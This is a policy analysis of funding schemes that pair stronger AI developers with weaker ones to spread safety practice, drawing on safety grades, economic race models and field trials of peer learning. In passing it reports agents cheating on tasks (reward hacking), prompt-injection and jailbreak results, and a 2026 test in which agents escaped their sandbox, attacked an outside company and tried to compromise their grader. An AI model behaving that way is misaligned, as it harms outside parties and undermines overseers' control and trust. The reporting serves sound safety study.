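# Incentive schemes that pair stronger and weaker AI developers to spread safety practice

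## Why safety practice spreads slowly and what a pairing scheme is

A pairing scheme ties funding, access or legal relief to cooperation between a stronger and a weaker performer. Governments have used such schemes to improve hospitals, schools, research institutions and defence suppliers. Suppose one AI developer has a team that tests every model before release to see whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. It lets outsiders repeat the tests, and its staff know who decides what when a model fails. A second developer sells models of nearly the same capability but does little of this. A funder, perhaps a ministry or a foundation, could offer money to both developers, but only if both agree that the first developer's staff will spend half a year helping the second build a testing programme.

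The condition is essential because it means the funder pays for the help itself. With an ordinary grant, the second developer could hire consultants or buy computing time instead, and under an ordinary regulation, it would have to test and work out how on its own. "Stronger" and "weaker" describe only how good each partner is at the practice being shared, so a small company with excellent security can be the stronger partner of a much larger one with better models.

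### The levers

A funder can pay the weaker partner, for instance through a grant that can be spent only on work with a named helper. This gives the weaker partner a reason to ask for help, but the helper gains only what it receives from the grant. The funder can give the stronger partner a more direct incentive by paying it for either effort or results. Payment for effort reimburses or credits the help given, whatever the outcome, so a reluctant helper can send junior staff and still claim for their hours. Payment for results depends on measured improvement in the weaker partner. It rewards help that works, but someone has to measure the improvement, and the helper isn't reimbursed when the weaker partner ignores good advice.

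Other incentives don't require a grant. Under conditional access, only developers that meet a safety or cooperation requirement may use a model, enter a market, win a contract or join an information exchange. Under shared liability, several firms pay when one of them causes more harm than it can afford to cover, so each has a financial interest in how careful the others are. A government can also reduce the legal risk of cooperating by creating a safe harbour, a published rule under which an authority undertakes not to prosecute conduct within set limits, or to judge it leniently. A safe harbour makes it less risky to help another developer but provides no incentive to do so.

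### What there is to pass on

Safety practice is what a developer does to find and reduce the risks of its models. Testing is the most visible part. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades and compares nine developers, covers several kinds. Evaluations check whether a model can assist with cyberattacks or copy itself. Elicitation draws out a model's full ability, so that a low score is good evidence of low ability. Uplift trials are experiments that measure how much more harm people could do with the model's help. The other parts of safety practice are safeguards, which stop a released model from giving dangerous assistance; security, which keeps intruders away from the model and keeps the model inside its test environment; and incident response, which covers monitoring, reports to governments and peers, and who may halt a deployment.

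Some safety practice is easy to share because it comes as tools that anyone can download. Microsoft has released PyRIT, a toolkit for automated red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), and Cloudflare offers a harness for finding software vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* includes both among its examples. Know-how is harder to share. An engineer who has run a hundred evaluations can often tell whether a good result reflects a safe model or a badly built test, but may never have written down how.

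The same goes for operations. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, has argued for slower development. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, he says companies should use the extra time for work that includes better monitoring, data management, training environments and sandboxing, which means confining a model to an isolated system. A company can publish a policy on each of these and still not convey how its staff carry it out in practice. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, similarly argues that an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum can convey general principles and some information, while direct relations between developers allow a hands-on exchange of expertise.

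### Why it does not spread unaided

The helper bears the burden of transferring safety practice, while others get most of the benefit. Felstead, a lawyer writing about cooperation between leading developers, follows Amanda Askell and colleagues in calling safety a collective action problem, in which all developers would be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes it gains by holding back.

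Suppose that helping a weaker developer costs the stronger partner $2 million in staff time and prevents $20 million worth of harm. Suppose the helper receives 5 per cent of that benefit, because an accident at one developer would lead to costly rules for all of them. The helper declines because it would spend $2 million to gain $1 million, even though the help is worth ten times its cost. In general, a developer that faces cost *c* and receives a share *s* of the total benefit *B* will help only if *sB* exceeds *c*. To change its mind, a funder must add at least *c* − *sB*, which is $1 million here, and more once *c* includes the cost of strengthening a competitor.

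Amodei (2026) thinks safety practice spreads rather better than this reasoning suggests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals adopt published safety techniques and compete for staff who care about responsible conduct. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always take more interest in it afterward. Customers and the media sometimes create similar pressure. He concedes that the effect is strongest when the leading company sets the example, and that a company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field.

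His evidence is his recollection, and he has an interest in the conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible for any practice that job candidates can see from outside. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting effect but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit, which would mislead the rival about the practice's value. He also considers Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate". That criticism applies to pairing schemes too, since a helper can hardly teach a standard it has not met.

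Tests of misuse safeguards give a more direct reason to doubt that imitation is enough. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, a post on the site of the research organisation FAR.AI, reports attacks on four leading models under identical conditions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Breaking the safeguards on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, and breaking the weakest area of Grok's defences cost $24. Every weakness was to a class of attack with a known defence, and the post's proposed minimum standard consists entirely of defences that other developers already run.

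So the knowledge existed, but two large companies had not fully used it. The tests do not show why. If those companies lacked skilled staff, a partner could supply the skill. If they had decided the defences were not worth the expense or delay, visiting experts would change little, and only a change in the weaker partner's own incentives would help. The case for pairing depends heavily on which explanation is correct, and the explanation may well differ between developers.

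### How far apart developers are

For its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents and a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew, using absolute standards and no fixed weights for the indicators. The Institute averaged their grades into domain scores, then averaged those scores into an overall grade.

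| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
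| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The highest- and lowest-graded developers are 2.33 points apart on a scale that ends at 4.3, and the gap shows little sign of closing. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the press release for the previous edition, already reported that the top performers were widening the gap. Of the eight developers that the Institute graded both times, only Meta has since improved its overall grade, while OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek dropped. The comparison is slightly inexact because the newer edition has two new indicators and a new panel member, but if weaker developers were generally catching up, the grades would probably still show it.

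Imitation can also lower safety standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four highest-ranked companies, have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development at certain danger points. Some of the four now make a pause conditional on what competitors do.

A funder should be careful about choosing partners from this table, because the Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and finds it hard to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Of the five lowest-ranked developers, only Z.ai answered the survey, so a company that tested thoroughly and said nothing would look much like one that did not test. The Institute also leaves out practices on which companies publish too little, including the protection of model weights, the files that hold a trained model. Paying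 for results on safeguards against biological misuse would require an agreed way to judge whether they work and how they compare across models. None exists, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research group GovAI.

The Future of Life Institute publishes the grades to create reputational pressure, so they are a kind of incentive. A developer earns credit under one indicator for mentoring and funding outside safety researchers, but no indicator gives credit for improving another developer's safety practice.

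### Strength in one practice and weakness in another

An overall grade hides how developers' rankings change from one domain to another. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud failed risk assessment, where Meta received a D+, but both did better than Meta on current harms, the domain that draws on benchmarks of how models behave.

Developers' rankings change more sharply between tests of individual models. The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from 17 benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task, as the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent, the highest figure in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Google came first on another benchmark, which covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides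 instructions in material that the model reads. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives success rates within 15 attacks of 2.3 per cent against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 per cent against Gemini 4 Carbon.

Going by these numbers, Google could teach other developers how to resist prompt injection and learn from them about reward hacking. The contrast is partly between models, because Flash belongs to an older line than the Gemini 4 models. But the newer Gemini 4 Neon still cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs on Gray Swan's test, ten times Astra's rate.

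Accidents during testing in 2026 exposed a weakness that the grades had missed. OpenAI led the Institute's risk assessment domain for its broad evaluations and varied outside testers, based on evidence collected up to 3 June. In July, about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an internal OpenAI research model, escaped their sandbox during a test of hacking ability. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company outside the test. The firm also reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board and tried to compromise the system grading them. Anthropic, Meta and Google also disclosed or confirmed in 2026 that some of their models had entered outside systems during tests. NDTV Profit's summary of Amodei's argument describes the similar incidents elsewhere as less severe.

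Designing a rigorous test and containing the model that takes it are separate skills, and the developers graded highest for test design have had trouble with containment. A scheme that permanently made the top three developers helpers and the rest pupils would have had some of these developers teaching containment in the summer of 2026. Roles would have to be assigned separately for each practice, and for containment the stronger partner might be a cloud or security company that doesn't build a leading model.

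### What already exists between AI developers

As of late 2026, no operating scheme appears to pay or require a leading AI developer to improve a weaker one's safety practice. The known arrangements pair leading developers with each other. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's models. Felstead welcomes the exercise but notes that it covered only models already released to the public. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, relays a report that the two companies were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's commercial models without keeping each other's data. They had not yet concluded it.

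In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning a safety standards body without government oversight, to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They are the three highest-graded developers in the Institute's table. A weaker developer might later adopt their standards, but nobody in these reports has offered to pay the three companies for helping it do so.

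OpenAI's Charter contains an older promise to help a rival. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start assisting it. This is nearly the reverse of a pairing scheme, because the help would go to a developer that is ahead in capability and already careful.

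## What each partner gains and loses

The fee that the stronger partner needs depends on what it loses and gains by helping. It spends staff time, at a cost *c*, and loses profit *r* if the help lets a rival catch up. But the help also lowers the probability of an accident at the weaker partner by Δ, and such an accident would cost the stronger partner *b*, for instance through stricter rules. The average gain is *b*Δ, so the stronger partner takes part only if the fee is at least

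*c* + *r* − *b*Δ.

The loss from rivalry, *r*, should be a separate term because it varies so much between practices. A developer that teaches a rival to stop its AI agents from cheating on tasks also gives that rival a better product to sell. Teaching the rival to block questions about biological weapons probably wins it few customers, so *r* should be much smaller, and a smaller incentive should be enough to secure the help.

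The weaker partner receives funding and reduces its own expected loss from an accident, but it has to show outsiders where its testing fails and then follow their advice, which may delay a release. It joins if the funding and the avoided loss together outweigh these burdens. The developers most in need of help may be the hardest to attract. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that financial incentives may lead reckless labs to reject even convincing safety research. A voluntary scheme could therefore attract mostly developers that were already fairly careful.

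### A worked example

These figures are invented. Helping costs the stronger partner $2 million in staff time and $5 million in lost profit. An accident at the weaker partner would cost the stronger one $300 million, and the help makes that accident 1 percentage point less likely, which reduces the stronger partner's expected loss by $3 million. It needs a fee of 2 + 5 − 3 = $4 million to break even. The weaker partner has costs of $1.5 million and avoids $1 million of expected loss, so it needs $0.5 million. If an accident would do $2 billion of harm to the public, the funder pays $4.5 million to reduce expected public harm by 0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million.

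If the stronger partner would lose $25 million in profit instead of $5 million, its fee rises to $24 million. That is more than the harm avoided, so the scheme is no longer worth funding. The limit for *r*, the lost profit, is $20.5 million. Some of that profit goes to the weaker partner or to customers who get a better deal, so it isn't all a loss to society, but the funder still has to cover it. Any estimate of *r* for AI developers is a guess, though trials of paired learning in other fields give some evidence on rivalry.

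### When the funder cannot see the effort

The $4 million fee assumes that the funder can tell whether the stronger partner does the work. Timesheets alone can't settle that.

Suppose the funder can see $0.5 million of the staff cost and the other $1.5 million is hidden. The funder reimburses the visible part and pays a bonus if a later test shows that the weaker partner has improved. The test is unreliable. It shows improvement 70 per cent of the time if the helper makes the hidden effort and 40 per cent of the time if it doesn't, perhaps because the weaker partner was improving anyway.

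Making the effort costs the helper $1.5 million in staff time and $5 million in lost profit, and brings it $3 million in reduced accident risk. A helper that holds back avoids the costs and forgoes the benefit. Since effort raises the chance of a bonus by only 30 percentage points, the bonus must be at least

(1.5 + 5 − 3) / 0.3 ≈ $11.7 million.

The funder pays this bonus 70 per cent of the time, or about $8.2 million on average. With the $0.5 million reimbursement, it can expect to spend about $8.7 million on the stronger partner, more than twice the fee it would pay if it could see the helper's effort. A helper that did nothing would still win the bonus 40 per cent of the time and could expect to collect $4.7 million. The funder has to pay that much extra because an honest helper must do at least as well.

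In general, if *h* is the hidden cost and the chances of a good test result are *p*₁ with effort and *p*₀ without it, the bonus must be at least (*h* + *r* − *b*Δ) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀). Each dollar of profit lost to rivalry therefore raises the minimum bonus by more when the test is less reliable. With the unreliable test, each extra dollar of lost profit adds $3.33 to the bonus and $2.33 to the expected outlay.

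| What the funder can observe | Expected payment to the stronger partner if *r* is $5 million | If *r* is $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| The effort itself | $4.0 million | $24.0 million |
| A good test (90 per cent success with effort, 10 per cent without) | $4.4 million | $26.9 million |
| A poor test (70 per cent with effort, 40 per cent without) | $8.7 million | $55.3 million |

With the poor test, the scheme is no longer worthwhile once *r* passes about $9.6 million, less than half the limit when effort is visible. The funder could ask the helper for a $4.7 million deposit to recover the excess, but a company might well refuse to stake that much on an unreliable test. The same arithmetic applies to any bonus for results, including the bonus scale for English hospitals. AI developers face an awkward choice because rivalry should matter least for safeguards against biological misuse, but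 there is still no agreed way to compare those safeguards.

### What makes rivals cooperate

Each partner also has to consider what the other will do. A helper may send its engineers and find that the weaker partner ignores them. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat responsible development as a game in which each of two companies either cooperates, by maintaining an acceptable investment in safety, or defects. Suppose one company believes that the other will cooperate with probability *p*. It should cooperate if

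*p* × (both cooperate) + (1 − *p*) × (it cooperates alone)

is greater than

*p* × (it defects alone) + (1 − *p*) × (both defect),

where each bracket stands for the company's own payoff in that case. Five conditions make this more likely, and a pairing scheme could affect all of them.

| Condition | Meaning for a company | What a pairing scheme could do |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | It thinks the other will probably cooperate | Place helpers where they can see whether the weaker partner follows through |
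| Shared upside | It gains more when both cooperate | Pay only when both take part |
| Low exposure | It loses less if it cooperates alone | Reimburse effort even when the weaker partner ignores advice |
| Low advantage | It gains less by defecting alone | Withdraw access to a model or market from a defector |
| Shared downside | It loses more when both defect | Make each partner pay towards the other's accidents |

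Companies can do all of this while still competing. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the same research, illustrates low exposure with electronics. Manufacturers had to use lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so a company that switched risked losing little to a competitor that didn't.

Trust depends heavily on how well companies can observe each other. In the economic model of *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster would prefer to stop development if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't monitor one another well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will give way. Engineers who spend half a year working at a partner company learn a good deal about whether it keeps its word. The fee formula omits this benefit, which the weaker partner may well see as a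 drawback.

Askell and colleagues also note that when cooperation raises two companies' combined payoff but leaves one worse off, they are more likely to cooperate if they can redistribute the gain. Redistribution isn't enough in the invented example, because the partners together lose $4.5 million before any funding. Either outside money has to cover that loss or *b* has to rise. If an accident at the weaker partner cost the stronger one $750 million, perhaps through shared liability, the stronger partner would gain $0.5 million by helping for free, just enough to cover the weaker partner's shortfall.

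Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the game is simpler than real life. Companies can cooperate to varying degrees, and a company may neglect safety without deciding to defect, because it failed to foresee the consequences. Pairing is well suited to preventing such oversights, since a more experienced partner can point out what the company has missed.

### Whether a safer developer speeds up

So far the weaker partner has kept the whole gain in safety, but it might instead trade some of it for speed. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues of how this could happen. In this scenario, researchers discover a cheap way to make AI systems safer, and every company learns it. Because each level of performance is now safer, companies accept more dangerous systems with higher performance to beat their rivals.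 A few years later, the systems in use are as risky as before.

The general term is risk compensation. Competition makes it worse but isn't necessary for it. Phil Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* shows that it can occur with a single lab. Let *x* be the capability of the system the lab deploys and *y* the safety work that others have done for it. In the simplest version of the model, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*x*/*y*). The lab receives *x* + *k* if it avoids catastrophe and nothing otherwise, where *k* is how much it prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. If *y* is larger than *k*, the lab's best choice is *x* = *y* − *k*.

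If *k* is zero, the lab raises capability exactly in proportion to safety work, and the chance of survival stays at about 37 per cent however much others contribute. If *k* is positive, which Trammell thinks is more typical, extra safety work lowers the chance of survival. When *k* = 1, for example, doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 leads the lab to triple capability from 1 to 3, and the chance of survival falls from 61 to 47 per cent.

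These results depend on strong assumptions. The lab must be limited by fear of an accident, so that it would deploy something much more capable if safety were no concern. Extra capability must also keep adding value without limit. In the competitive model, total risk rises only if the safety improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice. A partial loss of the safety benefit is more plausible. Trammell cites Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, but adds that many later studies in various fields found little or no such effect.

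If a developer already builds the most capable system it can, better safety won't make it go faster. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary, and expects companies that care little about safety to be near it. Safety improvements would then help most at careless companies, which favours pairing. One commenter on Trammell's post argues similarly that AI developers currently show little restraint, so better safety would not speed them up much. Trammell broadly agrees but thinks this could change, and it may already be changing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that the heads of several leading developers have backed Amodei's call to slow down. If they do slow down, better safety could tempt them to speed up again.

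Fudenberg and Koh's model is somewhat reassuring. Two firms choose how fast to develop while a safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm passes the threshold. Faster safety progress favours restraint over racing, partly because firms that stay within the threshold can then grow faster without risk. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. Both firms face the same threshold, so the model doesn't cover one firm teaching the other.

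Better safeguards make a given model safer but may encourage a developer to release a more powerful one. Better testing may instead show the developer that its model is more dangerous than it thought. Trammell suggests evaluations as a way to lower risk without leading developers to take more risks in response, although evaluations could backfire for other reasons. A funder worried about speed would therefore have reason to start with testing.

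In the invented example, the scheme remains worthwhile even with a fair amount of risk compensation. If the weaker partner trades half of its safety gain for speed, Δ falls to 0.005. The two partners then need $6.5 million between them, and the public avoids $10 million of harm. The scheme is no longer worth its cost when the weaker partner trades away about 65 per cent of the gain. This calculation treats *r* as fixed, which favours the scheme, because a faster rival would take more of the stronger partner's profit.

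### Which developers to help

Studies of AI races reach different conclusions about whether it is good for a weaker developer to catch up. Askell and colleagues expect close competition at the front to make cooperation harder, because each company gains more by cutting corners. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci find in *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, which offered a way to catch up. That result comes from people playing a simplified game, so it is weak evidence of how often a company's board would do the same.

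*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about competing states, offers a way to reconcile these findings. A competitor that is far behind has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners. One that is moderately behind and badly wants to beat its opponent has the most reason to take risks, and in that case the danger falls if it catches up. If the two are less hostile, catching up makes the race more dangerous.

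*Information in risky technology races* uses another race model and supports a different choice of partner. It concludes that if the losers of a race can also cause a disaster, policymakers should focus on the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. A pairing scheme can follow that advice, since the partner that is weaker on safety may have the most capable models. But that company is also the rival that others least want to strengthen, so *r* will be high.

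### Subsidies, consultants and rules

A funder could skip the stronger partner and give money directly to the weaker one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. Cheaper computing power for one developer can at first make a disaster more likely, because the developer uses it to compete. A large enough subsidy reverses the effect, because rivals can't keep up and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. If safety and performance trade off strongly, a subsidy that brings developers closer together encourages both to cut corners on safety, and the funder does better to support the more productive one. Supporting a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often makes things worse.

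Pairing avoids part of this problem because the weaker partner receives help instead of computing power, and an engineer who teaches containment is harder to divert to training a larger model. The weaker partner can still cut its own safety budget by the value of the help, so a funder would want that partner to commit to maintaining its budget.

Help can also support a bargain that cash can't. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), another preliminary draft, models a leader that wants a laggard to stop pursuing a dangerous technology. A single payment wouldn't work because the laggard could take it and keep racing. The laggard wouldn't trust a promise of regular payments, because the leader would have no reason to continue them once it was far enough ahead. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race if the leader breaks the deal. The model is about states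 that share technical discoveries. When the rewards for winning are high, the bargain works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. Still, the model suggests that a pairing scheme could exchange help for a limit on speed, which would address risk compensation directly.

A hired consultant doesn't compete with the weaker partner, so its *r* is zero. Its *b* is also negligible. In the invented example, it would do the same work for $2 million instead of $4 million. If effort were hidden and the test poor, it would need a bonus of $5 million, and the expected cost would be $4 million instead of $8.7 million. On those figures, a consultant that achieved four-fifths of the risk reduction would still be better value. The argument for paying a rival therefore depends on knowledge that consultants lack, such as experience of running dangerous-capability tests on a leading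 model. Where former employees of the leading developers sell that experience, a funder should probably hire them.

A binding rule applies whether or not labs want to take part. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares rules in a model of three competing labs, using an illustrative scenario in which development at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Raising every lab's share of computing power for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent lowers that chance to 53.6 per cent. A common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1 per cent and lengthens the period of rapid progress from 18 months to 69. If only one lab observes the limit, the risk falls much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. The exact numbers depend on the scenario, but spreading safety practice seems to be a poor substitute for limiting speed where speed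 is the main danger.

Askell and colleagues warn that regulators may not understand the technology well enough to set good rules, and that AI companies can move to another country. Pairing is a useful addition to a rule because it supplies the know-how to comply. Suppose the weaker partner in the invented example would lose $10 million in sales by failing to meet a legal standard. The help would be worth $9.5 million to it after its own costs, so it could pay the $4 million fee itself.

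The American nuclear industry combines the two approaches. After the Three Mile Island accident, it created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice among their operators. Askell and colleagues report that experts generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. They suggest this may be because the Institute has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can impose real penalties.

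## Trials of paired learning

A pairing scheme is worth paying for only if the weaker partner learns something. Economists have tested whether this happens among schoolteachers, sales agents and small-business owners by randomly assigning partners to some people and comparing them with others who had none. Nobody appears to have run such a trial with AI developers.

### Learning from a stronger partner

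The experiment most like a pairing scheme took place in Tennessee, where school principals already rated every teacher from 1 to 5 on 19 skills, such as asking questions and managing pupils' behaviour. In *Learning Job Skills from Colleagues at Work*, Papay, Taylor and colleagues used these ratings to match weak teachers with stronger ones in the same school. The weak teachers averaged 3 or less overall and scored below 3 in at least one skill. An algorithm chose partners who scored 4 or more in as many of those low-scoring skills as possible.

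The algorithm paired teachers in all 14 schools in the trial, and the researchers picked seven schools at random to receive their lists of pairs. Principals there introduced the partners and encouraged them to watch each other teach, go over past evaluations and plan improvements together for the rest of the school year. The programme offered no extra pay. The other seven schools carried on as usual, so the researchers could compare weak teachers who were offered a partner with similar teachers who had been matched but not offered one.

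By the end of the year, the weak teachers' pupils scored 0.12 standard deviations higher in maths and reading than the comparison teachers' pupils, roughly the difference between having a median teacher and one from the bottom quarter. Fourteen schools is a small sample, but a gap this large would arise only about 3 per cent of the time if pairing had no effect. The estimated gain was larger the following year, at 0.25, but about a third of the teachers had dropped out of the data by then and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

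The partner's specific strengths seem to have mattered more than their overall ability. When those strengths covered more than about half of the weak teacher's weaknesses, the gain was 0.19. Otherwise it was 0.04, which could easily be due to chance. The partner's general record of raising test scores made no clear difference, and some partners were only average teachers who were strong in the skills the weak teacher lacked. The partners' own pupils did no worse as a result of the time the partners spent helping.

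Tennessee then planned a far larger test. Vanderbilt University's *5M study looks at TN teacher evaluation data and collaboration* (2015) announced a randomised experiment in 1,453 schools. Education Week (2017) reported that the researchers had not finished evaluating the programme at that scale. The federal grant ended in 2020, but the Institute of Education Sciences' grant page, *Using Teacher Evaluation Data to Drive Instructional Improvement* (2015), gives no results. The case for matching people by skill therefore rests mainly on the small first trial.

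In *Mentors or Teachers?*, Brooks, Donovan and Johnson (2017) compared mentoring with classroom teaching for inexperienced women running very small businesses in a Kenyan slum. The sample was 372 women, according to J-PAL's *Local Mentorship and Business Training to Increase Profits among Microenterprises in Kenya*. Some received a mentor, an experienced entrepreneur from the same community, and others took a formal business course. Mentoring raised profits by 20 per cent compared with the control group. The course changed how the women ran their businesses but had no effect on profits. In the published version (2018), Brooks and colleagues add that the gains from mentoring were large at first and faded as the pairs stopped meeting. They attribute the gains to the mentors' specific local knowledge, which the general teaching didn't supply. If the same is true of safety practice, a good manual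 will not replace an experienced helper.

Firms can learn from one another too. Cai and Szeidl (2018), in *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, recruited 2,820 young firms in Nanchang, China, with an average of 36 employees. They randomly placed 1,500 of them in groups of about ten and told the rest that there was no room. The managers in each group met every month for a year, typically touring one member's premises and then discussing management, borrowing, suppliers and hiring for hours. By the end of the year, the meetings had raised sales by 8.1 per cent relative to the control firms. A year after the meetings ended, the difference was 10.3 per cent.

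Firms grew faster when they were randomly grouped with larger firms, and their management practices improved. Both results suggest learning. But managers also found customers, suppliers and joint-venture partners in their groups, so part of the growth came from new business. The 8.1 per cent figure is therefore an upper estimate of the effect of learning.

### What a joint reward adds

The bonus for results in the previous section is based on the assumption that a helper will withhold help unless paid. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) tested a joint reward at an American call centre that sells television, phone and internet services. Its agents differed widely in skill. Although the company distributed calls at random, an agent at the 75th percentile brought in about 48 per cent more revenue per call than one at the 25th.

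The researchers randomly divided 52 sales managers, along with their 653 agents, into four groups. Every agent received a randomly chosen partner from the same group, and screens around the office displayed each pair's joint results. One group got nothing more, as a control. In the meetings group, partners filled in worksheets about their difficulties, asked each other for advice and could meet again over a free lunch. In the prize group, the researchers put pairs into sets of three each week and gave a prize worth about $50 to the pair in each set whose revenue per call had risen most. The last group had both meetings and prizes. All of this lasted four weeks. Another 83 agents in a distant office, who knew nothing about the experiment, provided a second comparison.

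| What the pairs received | Revenue per call during the four weeks | Twenty weeks after they ended |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 24 per cent higher | 18 to 21 per cent higher |
| Prizes | 13 per cent higher | No detectable difference |
| Meetings and prizes | Similar to meetings alone | 18 to 21 per cent higher |

These figures come from a preliminary version. The published version of *Workplace Knowledge Flows* reports an average gain from meetings of more than 15 per cent, with effects that lasted at least 20 weeks.

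The most likely explanation is that the prizes made agents work harder for a month, while the meetings taught them something. Most of the completed worksheets contained practical advice, such as what to do when a customer has trouble with a credit check, and the agents who wrote down such advice kept the largest gains. Weak agents improved most when paired with strong ones, whose own sales held steady. Having a named partner did little by itself, since the meetings group outperformed the control group by about as much as it outperformed the distant office.

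The main obstacle seems to have been that weaker agents were reluctant to ask. One said that an "intimidation factor" had kept her from approaching colleagues and that the meetings gave her an excuse to do so. The company's sales team leaders had expected the joint reward to get people to share.

Helpers may still need paying in other settings. The agents had idle time between calls, so they gave up little by helping. Part of their commission depended on outperforming colleagues, but one colleague's improvement would rarely have affected it. In the earlier fee formula, both the cost of helping and the loss from rivalry were therefore close to zero, so a fee should make little difference. The prize was also modest, worth about $13 a week on average, because agents valued it at about $40 and only one pair in three won. A larger reward might have had a larger effect.

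The learners had their own reasons to improve. Sales agents earned commission, shopkeepers kept their profits, and Tennessee used teachers' ratings in decisions about tenure. Papay and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where nobody rewards the skill being taught. They also suspect that the stronger teachers, who may have given their time to support a one-year research project, would want compensation in a permanent programme.

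Managers in the Nanchang trial who attended at least ten of the twelve meetings and answered the surveys received a government certificate that improved their access to public funding and training programmes. They valued it at about 0.7 per cent of a year's profit, and average attendance was 87 per cent. Control firms received the same certificate for answering the surveys, so it can't explain the difference in growth. Cai and Szeidl didn't test meetings without the certificate, so nobody knows how many managers would have come anyway. But they estimate that the meetings brought in about twice what they cost, yet the firms hadn't organised any themselves. A funder may sometimes need to pay partners only enough to get them to meet.

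### Sharing with rivals

Cai and Szeidl also tested whether managers withhold useful information from competitors. They told randomly chosen managers about two little-known financial offers. One was a government grant to the firm of up to 200,000 yuan (about $32,000), which a competitor could use to win business. The other was a savings product for the manager's own money, which would not help a competing firm. The researchers checked whether managers they had not told also applied.

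Having an informed member made the other managers 41 percentage points more likely to apply for the grant in groups with relatively few competitors, but only about 20 points more likely in groups with more. For the savings product, the increases were 34 and 36 points, respectively. So competition roughly halved the spread of information when it could help a rival firm, and otherwise had no visible effect.

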